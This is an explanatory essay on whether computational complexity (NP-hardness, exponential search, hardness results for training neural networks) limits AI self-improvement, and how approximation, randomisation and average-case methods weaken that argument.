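# Computational complexity as a limit on AI self-improvement, and how approximate, randomised and average-case algorithms weaken it

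## The basic ideas of complexity theory and of AI self-improvement

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem, and how fast that need grows as the problem gets bigger. Its best-known results concern problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, including many in scheduling and routing. The modern theory dates from the 1960s, as does the idea that an AI system good enough at research could help build a better one, which could then do even better research.

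According to one argument, AI progress must be slow because improving an AI system means solving problems that are hard to compute. In this argument, a complexity barrier is a lower bound, proved or conjectured, on the computation a problem needs. Evaluating the argument requires some definitions from complexity theory and an understanding of the self-improvement loop.

### Running time and input size

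In complexity theory, a problem is a general question, such as "What is the shortest tour through a given set of cities?" An instance is one particular input, for example one map. The letter n stands for the size of the instance, which could be the number of cities or the number of symbols needed to write the input. An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of n.

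An algorithm can take much longer on some inputs than on others of the same length, so theorists usually measure its time on the slowest. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the question, defines the worst-case running time T(n) as the maximum number of steps over all inputs of length n. If an algorithm is slow on a single input of length 50, T(50) is therefore large, even if the algorithm is fast on every other input of that length.

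Big-O notation describes how T(n) grows. An algorithm runs in O(g(n)) time if there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, an algorithm that needs 3n² + 20n + 5 steps runs in O(n²) time, because 4n² exceeds that sum for every n ≥ 21. The notation leaves out the factor 3, the smaller terms and the values of T(n) below n = 21.

What remains is often the part that matters most, as the number of steps at three sizes shows:

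| Growth | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, 10,000 steps take a hundred-thousandth of a second. The 2⁵⁰ steps take 13 days, and the 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. On a computer a thousand times as fast, an n² algorithm can handle inputs about 32 times as large in the same time, while a 2ⁿ algorithm can increase n by only about 10.

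Theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on an input of length n stays below n^k + k for some fixed number k. One reason for this definition is that it barely depends on the machine. A Turing machine, the simple abstract computer used in the theory, can generally simulate more efficient designs while at most squaring or cubing the running time. The definition is only a rough guide to practical speed. Cook points out that no computer could finish n¹⁰⁰ steps even at n = 10, and that some known n³ methods have constants too large for practical use.

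### P, NP and 3-SAT

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Deciding whether a road network connects two towns is in P, but nobody knows whether 3-SAT is.

An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula built from clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true at once. Here is an example from Cook, with the variables renamed:

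(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Suppose the proposed assignment makes a and b true and c and d false. The first and third clauses hold because a is true, the second because b is true, and the fourth because c is false. Checking each of the four clauses once is enough to confirm that the assignment works. If a and c were true and b and d false, the second clause would fail because all three of its terms would be false.

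Finding a satisfying assignment by trial and error can take far longer than checking one. This formula's four variables allow only 2⁴ = 16 assignments, and nine of them satisfy it, so a reader will soon find one by hand. A formula with a hundred variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, the number in the corner of the table, and perhaps only one of them works. Checking a proposed assignment still takes a single pass through the clauses.

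NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a reasonably short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. The definition does not require certificates for no-answers. Nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and theorists doubt that one exists. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve the problem does not need the certificate.

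Little is lost by basing the theory on yes-or-no questions, even though engineers want actual designs. For example, a fast method for deciding 3-SAT can also be used to find a solution when one exists. One could set the first variable to true and ask whether the remaining formula still has a solution, changing the variable to false if it does not. Repeating this for each of the n variables produces a full assignment after about n questions.

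There are faster methods than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. In October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and a computer has checked the proof step by step. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) covered the news. No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm, which would be a much larger step.

### Reductions and NP-hardness

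A reduction is a fast translation that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so if the first problem is hard, the second is too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), describes the problem of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another.

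The formula above can be turned into a clique problem. Each term in each clause becomes an imaginary person, which gives twelve people. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and their terms do not contradict each other, so "a" and "not a" are never friends. The formula has a solution exactly when these people include a clique of four. People from the same clause are never friends, so a clique of four has exactly one member from each clause. Its terms do not conflict, so they can all be true at once, which satisfies the formula. Conversely, any solution makes at least one term true in each clause, and picking one true term per clause gives a clique of four.

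A fast algorithm for finding cliques would therefore yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, so finding cliques is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The direction of the translation is easy to get backwards. To show that designing a chip is hard, one must translate 3-SAT into chip design. The reverse translation shows only that chip design is no harder than 3-SAT, and engineers routinely make translations of this kind so that they can run a 3-SAT program on the result.

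A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. In 1971 Cook proved that 3-SAT has this property, and a year later Richard Karp used reductions to extend the result to 20 other problems. Karp later judged, in *P Versus NP*, that most combinatorial problems that come up in practice belong to the same family and are most likely hard. Fortnow estimates that the family contains tens of thousands of problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them could be used to solve all of them in polynomial time, which would prove that P equals NP.

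Whether P equals NP is an open question as of December 2026. Most theorists expect that they differ. As evidence, Cook cites decades of failed attempts by programmers and engineers with strong commercial reasons to succeed. Fortnow, writing on the Computational Complexity blog on 3 December, also believes they differ, but doubts that any person or machine will prove it within his lifetime. NP-hardness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP.

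If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were practical, a computer could quickly find any solution that it could quickly check. Cook's examples include mathematical proofs and aeroplane wings. A better AI program might be another, provided that someone had a fast and reliable test for "better".

### The conditions built into a hardness theorem

If P differs from NP, no deterministic algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time as the input size n tends to infinity. This limit is narrower than the word "hard" suggests, and the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* bases much of its argument on how often people forget these qualifications.

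Under the "every instance" standard, an algorithm fails if it is slow on a few unusual inputs, however well it does on the rest. Average-case analysis relaxes this standard by measuring running time on inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. Cook allows that P might differ from NP even if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm that works on most inputs.

An exact answer to a yes-or-no question is the correct one. When the task is to find the shortest tour or the smallest circuit, an exact answer is the best possible solution. Approximation relaxes this requirement by accepting any solution within a guaranteed ratio of the best.

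The condition about growth is the easiest to overlook. A theorem about n tending to infinity doesn't limit the running time at any single size. For example, it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that solves every instance up to n = 1,000 by looking up the answer in an enormous table. Such an algorithm exists in principle, although nobody could build the table. Analysis at finite sizes relaxes the condition by counting the steps an algorithm needs on the inputs people actually have.

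Randomised algorithms relax a fourth condition, determinism, by making random choices and allowing a small, controllable probability of error on any input.

Dropping a condition removes one guarantee that a problem is hard, but the problem may still be hard. Some problems, for example, have been proved NP-hard even to approximate, so each case needs its own check.

### The self-improvement loop

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of AI self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer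 Yudkowsky later recast the idea as a question about growth rates, asking how much further improvement a machine gains by using its abilities to improve itself.

The loop can start before anyone builds Good's ultraintelligent machine. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a version that starts with any AI able to speed up AI research. The research yields systems that are more capable, or that run faster and more cheaply, so a laboratory can run more of them. These systems then do more and better research. The loop can also be partial, as when an AI system selects or generates training data for its successor and people do everything else.

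Part of the loop is now ordinary practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code reached 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers still approve the code.

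The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, and adds that human review of all this code has become a bottleneck. The company also gives each new model a test that is closer to research. The model receives a program that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so they do not carry over to real training runs. The procedure matters more to the complexity argument than the size of the speedups, because the model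 searches for a faster program and keeps what works without having to prove that it has found the fastest.

People still choose the goals, and Anthropic reports large gaps in the model's judgement about which problems are worth pursuing. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which it said had not yet happened. The self-improvement loop is broader and also covers research that people and AI systems do together.

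### A ceiling and a speed limit

A claim that something "limits" the loop can refer to a ceiling or a speed limit. A ceiling is a level of capability that no amount of further research would exceed. A speed limit restricts how quickly the loop can raise capability, however high it may eventually get.

A limit on capability can exist without slow progress, and vice versa. A system that halves its distance from some maximum level every month covers seven-eighths of the way there in three months. Another system might have no maximum, but need twice as much computation for each further unit of capability as for the last. At a fixed rate of computation, each unit would take twice as long as the one before, and progress would soon become imperceptible. Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish hard limits from frictions. Hard limits, which can be physical, logical or complexity-theoretic, may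 be far above present systems, while frictions slow growth along the way and bend it into an S-shaped curve.

Computability theory sets absolute limits. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt, however long the algorithm runs. NP-hardness is a different obstacle because it concerns how much computation a problem needs. Exhaustive search can solve 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem, at any size, given enough steps. NP-hardness therefore sets a ceiling only if the supply of computation is fixed. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point with a simple model. If each round of improvement gets the same amount of computation, the gains shrink from round to round and may converge on a finite level. Gains can continue if the supply grows, but they require more and more computation.

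A limit on how intelligent machines can become would not by itself refute Good's conclusion, which requires only that the limit be far above human ability. NP-hardness is mainly relevant to a separate question, how long the improvement would take.

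## Set out the argument that hard problems slow self-improvement

The best-known argument that hard problems would slow self-improvement comes from the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, who published it in two essays in 2014. Naam was replying to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who had predicted in 1993 that machines would design ever smarter machines in ever less time. Several computer scientists have made similar arguments, some more careful. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen rebuilt the argument as a list of premises in order to attack it.

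### Versions of the argument

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam suspects that designing intelligence is hard in the same way as simulating chemistry. To model a molecule exactly, a computer has to solve the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics, which is impractical for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even the fastest of these take time that grows with the square of the system's size. Chemistry is still hard to simulate, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. If the difficulty of designing intelligence grew with the square of the intelligence sought, each new AI would improve on the last by a smaller percentage, and the gains would level off at a doubling. In his second essay, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, Naam suggests that the difficulty might even grow exponentially.

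Both essays rely on an analogy. Naam offers no reduction to show that designing a better AI is NP-hard. His other example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, then uses those to design the next ones. This loop never became a runaway, since each doubling took about as long as the one before. But a constant doubling time still means exponential growth, so the example is better evidence against a runaway than against rapid progress.

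An online commenter had made a more specific case around 2011. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory involve versions of two NP-hard problems, the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest tour) and graph colouring (giving linked items different colours from a limited set). The commenter reasoned that if P differs from NP by a wide enough margin, efforts to improve hardware and software could soon hit diminishing returns. The commenter expected this to matter mainly for an AI that improved its software without getting better hardware, and cited strong versions of the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason to think the limit severe. The refutation of that hypothesis removed this reason, though P may still differ from NP.

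Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that if P differs from NP, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, which will improve only with more hardware, not more intelligence. The claim about hardware does not follow, because even if P differs from NP, somebody may find an algorithm that gets better approximations out of the same computer. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, gave less weight to such limits, pointing out that a superintelligence would not have to solve undecidable problems and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

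The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), because he addresses the usual reply. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that AI often handles such problems with heuristics, methods that usually work but carry no guarantee. He answers that heuristics have limits too, and that there are problems even a superhuman intelligence could not approximate well. Such problems exist, but Walsh does not show that AI research depends on any of them. He also expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and was arguing only that its intelligence would not then grow exponentially.

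Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, made a looser remark that critics often group with these arguments. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), he wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems need not fear for lack of work, at least for now. He was writing about employment rather than self-improvement. His examples of impressive AI were chess and Go programs, and Branwen notes that this undermines the point, because both games are computationally hard and computers already play them better than people. In 2025, according to Cosmic Log's *Prediction*, Myhrvold expected AI to reach human level but thought it needed at least one more "miracle", the ability to create new abstract concepts and reason about them, which has little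 to do with complexity.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, returned to the subject in April 2026 with *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams (2026) argues that no theorem can establish what an "intelligence" could do, whereas complexity theory covers every possible algorithm for a problem, including those nobody has thought of. Natural problems are so often hard, he writes, that a superintelligent AI would probably be limited by them just as people are. The strength of this version is its generality, since a lower bound on a problem applies to any future AI that runs on an ordinary computer, however clever it is. But Adams is mainly arguing against drastic measures to stop AI, and he does not identify a hard problem that an AI would have to solve to improve itself.

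### The argument as a list of premises

Branwen's list concerns the effects of AI on the world in general. Applied to self-improvement, it has five premises:

1. Most of the tasks involved in improving AI belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best AI can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than people or earlier AIs can.
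4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards do not add up to much, even over a long time or across many AIs.

Each AI would then be only a little better than the last at building its successor, and progress would be slow. The argument needs all five premises. In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, an early reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the whole question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being true together.

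The best evidence that improving AI requires solving hard problems would be a reduction from 3-SAT to some task that AI developers cannot avoid. Such reductions exist for several tasks in chip design and neural network training. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that developers can do without the hard version of the task. Branwen gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates less well than a person. Its owner can paint white lines on the floor or add barcodes so that the robot always knows where it is. An AI developer can similarly change the task, for example by choosing a network design that suits the available chips instead of looking for the best chip for a given network.

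A complexity theorist who replied to Branwen online doubted that this always works. The theorist accepted the usual caveats about worst cases and unproven assumptions, but objected that many naturally arising problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. Examples include finding mathematical proofs, checking that a program always does what it should, predicting chaotic systems, and scheduling an airline's flights to earn the most revenue. Airlines work hard on scheduling heuristics and probably still miss the best timetable.

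These examples support the premise that hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes, if "solvable" means finding the best answer. Airlines nevertheless run large networks with timetables that may not be the best possible. The premise would fail for AI research if imperfect methods gave useful results at the sizes developers work with. Naam listed some cases of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems, but this part of his evidence has weakened because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without solving the general problem.

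Other readers thought Branwen's side had overcorrected. One supporter had written that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about whether an AI could solve it, but withdrew the claim after others objected. They pointed out that sorting a list takes roughly n log n steps and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum systems appears to take exponential time on ordinary computers and is hard in practice. On this view, complexity is a decent heuristic for practical difficulty, particularly if the result covers typical inputs and approximate answers. That seems right, and it gives some weight to the argument that hard problems slow self-improvement, even without a proof. Learning that a task is NP-hard should make one less confident that a fast general method exists, though it gives no estimate of how many steps or years the task will take.

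### Limits that humans and machines share

The step from small sizes to small differences holds for brute-force search, where even a far faster computer can handle only slightly larger inputs. Aaronson (2008), in *Scott Aaronson's Feedback on Doron Zeilberger's Opinion 76, Dated Jan. 11, 2008*, speculated that brute force will in general be unavoidable for any intelligent entity, human or artificial. He reasoned that success with hard search problems is hit-or-miss, and that people who succeed usually have special knowledge of the problem's structure. Such knowledge could also make the premise fail, because two researchers with different knowledge of a problem's structure can differ enormously in what they can solve, although the same lower bound applies to both.

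Aaronson, a complexity theorist, has also warned against using P and NP to compare people with machines. In a passage that Branwen quotes, he writes that if P differs from NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computers and plausibly to human brains. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson gives the example of factoring large numbers into primes. As far as anyone knows, this is hard for both people and classical computers, but computers are clearly better at it.

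The theorist who criticised Branwen agreed on this point and illustrated it with Go. Working out who should win from a randomly chosen position may be beyond any possible computer, but a Go program only has to beat its opponents. In the self-improvement loop, the important comparison is between an AI and its successor. A limit that applies to both does not determine how much they will differ, so it is not evidence for either slow or fast improvement.

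### Whether small gains stay small

Chess offers some support for the premise that better problem-solving brings only slightly larger rewards. A January 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that over more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, while the ratings of chess programs rose in roughly a straight line. The post's author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it plausible that designing machines has similarly diminishing returns, but adds that nobody can know for sure.

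The line is straight partly because of the scale. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. Without draws, every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so when ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Walsh points out more generally that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale.

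Branwen uses chess to argue that small advantages decide contests. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of about 3358 in 2016. The difference of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 94%. If this is its chance of winning each game, ignoring draws, its chance of winning at least three games out of five is

0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² ≈ 99.8%.

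Carlsen would win about one match in 500. A smaller advantage needs a longer match to have the same effect. A player who wins 64% of games wins 75% of five-game matches, but about 99.8% of 101-game matches.

Small improvements can also have large effects in business. If a shipping company spends $97 of every $100 it takes in, cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by about a third. A reader of the LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* noted that the returns to intelligence vary by task, and that some tasks are practically impossible below a certain level. A small improvement that takes an AI past that level lets it do something its predecessor could not.

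Branwen also uses brains as an example. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before. Yet humans have changed the planet in ways that no other species has. Language and the ability to pass on knowledge also help explain this, but the comparison shows that very large effects are possible despite diminishing returns to a resource.

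However, contests are a poor guide to the speed of research. A runner who is 1% faster than everyone else may win every race but finish only slightly sooner. Likewise, a laboratory with slightly better AI could beat its rivals while AI research as a whole sped up only a little. For the self-improvement loop to accelerate, the gains have to increase how much research gets done.

### Compounding and copying

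A small gain can increase research output by reducing errors in long tasks. Suppose a project takes 300 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that makes a mistake on 2% of steps completes about 0.2% of its projects. An AI that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes about 5%, roughly 20 times as many. In real projects, researchers catch and correct many mistakes, so the actual advantage would usually be smaller.

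An improvement can also help produce later ones, as when a faster program speeds up the search for the next. The main objection is that developers tend to make the easiest and most valuable improvements first, which leaves harder and less valuable ones for later. *Why AI may not foom* recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers called such diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the idea that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors. In an example from Walsh, each gain is half the size of the one before, so the total approaches a limit.

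Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., every term is smaller than the last, but the sum eventually passes any number. It grows so slowly that after a million rounds the total is only about 14.4 times the first gain. The example therefore gives no reason to expect fast improvement unless the rounds get much shorter.

Researchers disagree about which pattern AI will follow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest. The premise that small rewards do not add up needs evidence that each improvement increases the difficulty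 of finding the next one by more than it increases the speed of the search. Evidence that the gain in speed is larger would defeat the premise.

Copying can make a large difference even if no single AI is much better than a person. A world-class Go player needs rare talent and at least 15 years of training, as Branwen observes, whereas anyone with the files can copy a trained program such as AlphaZero to another computer. The benefit depends on the kind of work. A million copies sharing one brute-force search can increase n by only about 20, because 2²⁰ is about a million. On a million separate tasks, the same copies do a million times as much work as one copy. AI research has elements of both. Copies can test many ideas at once, but some experiments must wait for the results of others, and all of them need computing power.

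Branwen concludes that any one of these objections destroys the argument. They do defeat it as a proof, but they don't show that self-improvement will be fast. The complexity theorist imagined that people take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as a human, and that this AI, even with far more computing power, then takes 100 years to make its own design twice as good. These figures are hypothetical, and they don't depend on NP-hardness, because AI design could be difficult for reasons that no theorem covers.

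A reader can test a claim that complexity will slow self-improvement by asking these questions:

- Which problem would the AI have to solve, and has anyone shown that this problem is hard?
- Does the hardness rest on a proof or on a conjecture, and does the conjecture still stand?
- How much computation does the problem need at the sizes that occur in practice?
- Would a nearly optimal answer be good enough?
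- Do random choices make the problem easier?
- Are typical instances as hard as the worst ones?
- Which limits remain after all of this?
- How much would the remaining difficulty slow the loop?
- Does the measured pace of AI progress fit that prediction?

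## Name the problem that self-improvement has to solve

A hardness theorem applies to one precisely stated problem. "Designing a better AI" is too vague for a theorem, because it specifies neither the input nor what counts as a correct answer. But theorists have studied several precise tasks that resemble it, such as training a neural network to the lowest possible error, finding the shortest program that fits some data, and learning to imitate people from examples. Each differs from what AI developers do.

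### Training a network to the lowest possible error

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Training means choosing the weights so that the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples.

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest proved that perfect training is hard even for a network of three neurons. The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons receive all the inputs, and an output neuron combines their results. Each neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds give the right answer on every example is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP.

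The proof is a reduction from a puzzle called set splitting, in which one must divide some items into two teams so that no listed group falls entirely within one team. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Putting 1 and 3 on one team and 2 on the other solves the puzzle. The reduction creates one network input for each item and these training examples:

| Input | Required answer | Reason |
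|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | always included |
| 100, 010, 001 | no | one for each item |
| 110 | yes | group {1, 2} |
| 011 | yes | group {2, 3} |

If the output neuron accepts an input only when both hidden neurons do, each hidden neuron can represent a team by rejecting the single-item inputs of that team's members. One hidden neuron accepts when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ > −½, so it rejects 100 and 001. The other accepts when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ > −½, so it rejects 010. Both accept 000, 110 and 011, so the network gets all six examples right.

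Conversely, any network that gets them right gives a valid split. A neuron that accepts 000 must have a threshold below zero. If it rejects both 100 and 010, the weights of items 1 and 2 are each no higher than this negative threshold. Their sum is lower still, so the neuron also rejects 110, which the network must accept. Items 1 and 2 therefore cannot be on the same team. Blum and Rivest add three extra inputs and six more examples to force the output neuron to combine the answers in the way assumed.

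The same paper gives a way round one of its hardness results. Training is also NP-complete for a variant with three-valued inputs, in which the output neuron fires when exactly one hidden neuron does. But a single neuron can fit any examples that this network can fit if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. For 100 inputs, that adds about 5,000 more. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the weights in polynomial time. A developer who only needs the right answers can therefore avoid the NP-hard problem by training the single neuron instead of the original network.

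Allowing the weights to be any real numbers makes exact training harder still. The problem then belongs to a complexity class called the existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. For example, x² + y² ≤ 1 and y² ≥ 2x² − 1 have the solution x = y = 0.

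3-SAT can be written in this form, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The equation a(1 − a) = 0 forces a to be 0 or 1, and the clause "a or b or not c" becomes (1 − a)(1 − b)c = 0. The class ∃ℝ therefore includes all of NP. Theorists believe it is larger, partly because a solution to a problem in ∃ℝ may involve irrational numbers, which no finite list of digits can give exactly, whereas a solution to 3-SAT is a list of trues and falses.

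Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that exact training is as hard as any problem in the class ∃ℝ. Their proof depends on network layouts chosen to be awkward. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such results, credits Zhang with a related proof in 1992 for networks with some weights fixed in advance. It adds that for some types of neuron the exact problem might be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve it however long it ran.

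In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022), Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues extended the result to an ordinary layout with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer. The neurons are rectified linear units, a very common type that outputs zero whenever the sum of its inputs is negative. The problem is NP-complete with only one output, but with two, some whole-number datasets can be fitted perfectly only if certain weights are irrational, so a computer that rounds its weights can never reach the exact minimum.

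AI developers do not need to cross this barrier. They round weights all the time and accept the small errors that result. Bertschinger and colleagues also note that a perfect fit always exists if a network has more hidden neurons than data points and no two points contradict each other. The theorem concerns error on the training examples, whereas developers want low error on new ones, and Bertschinger and colleagues know of no direct implication from one to the other. The theorem also does not rule out good heuristics such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error and has trained networks with millions of neurons.

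### The shortest program that fits the data

A more ambitious aim would be to find the best predictor of any kind, not just the best neural network. One way to define the best predictor is as the shortest program that reproduces the data. A short program that reproduces a large body of data must capture its patterns, because a program that merely stored the data would be about as long as the data. A text's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

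No algorithm can compute this length for every text. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program that goes through all possible texts in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. This search program might be only 100,000 bits long, yet it would print a text that no program of under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

The problem is uncomputable without a limit on running time, because of Turing's result about halting. With a limit, it becomes computable, since one can try every program up to a given length and stop each one when its time runs out, but this search may still take far too long. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open since about 1990.

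In the version of Hirahara's problem most relevant here, a learner sees random strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and gets a size limit k. Either some efficient program of size at most k labels every string correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing at random. Deciding which is true is intractable, even though the two cases are very different. The reduction uses random choices, so a fast method would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Hirahara also proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that matches a partly filled table of inputs and outputs, a task that resembles one step in chip design.

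The size limit matters a great deal because a larger program might predict the labels even when no program of size k can, and a learner free to use the larger one does not have to solve the hard problem. Theorists call learning "improper" when the learner may return any kind of rule that predicts well. Hirahara's theorem comes fairly close to this setting but does not reach it. An AI developer is usually nearer to the improper case, since a model twice as large as necessary costs more to run but still works.

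Extra data can also help. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) derives from NP-hardness that, for some learning tasks, a fast algorithm needs more examples than a slow one. A developer with plenty of data may therefore learn a task quickly even if it is hard to learn from the minimum number of examples.

### Searching all programs

Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, also described a search method, in one sense the best possible, for any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. It runs all programs in rounds. In round i, each program of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is its length in bits, so shorter programs get more time. If no program is the beginning of another, round i takes at most 2^i steps.

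Suppose a 20-bit program can find and check a solution in 1,000 steps. It gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps in round 30 and succeeds. All the rounds through round 30 take at most about 2³¹ steps in total, or about two seconds at a billion steps a second. In general, if the successful program is L bits long, the search takes 2^L times as long as the program would on its own, to within a small factor.

Since 2^L does not depend on the size of the instance, big-O notation leaves it out. In that notation, Levin's search is as fast as the fastest program for the problem, including programs that nobody has thought of. If P equals NP, it already finds solutions to satisfiable 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time. In practice the factor is overwhelming:

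| Length of the program | Factor 2^L |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million |
| 100 bits (about 12 characters) | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 8,000 bits (1,000 characters) | about 10²⁴⁰⁸ |

If the 1,000-step program were 100 bits long instead of 20, the search could take 80 quadrillion years. Blind search for better AI programs is therefore hopeless on any computer that anyone could build.

AI developers can use a system that proposes likely programs instead of searching blindly. If the system proposes a suitable program with probability p, it needs about 1/p attempts on average. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts does about as well as a blind search for a 10-bit program, however long the program it finds is. Starting from an existing program also helps. Specifying which single bit to change in an 8,000-bit program takes only 13 bits, compared with 8,000 bits to specify a new program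 of that length. In Anthropic's speed test, Claude likewise rewrites a program that already works. A better model should have a higher p, but Levin's arithmetic gives no estimate of how much higher. It also leaves out the computation needed to check each attempt, which can be large if checking requires training a new model.

### Learning to behave like a human

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to prove a complexity barrier to advanced AI. They conclude from their "Ingenia theorem" that creating human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, so any system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only when tested carelessly. If they are right, machine learning could not take the self-improvement loop to human ability, let alone beyond it.

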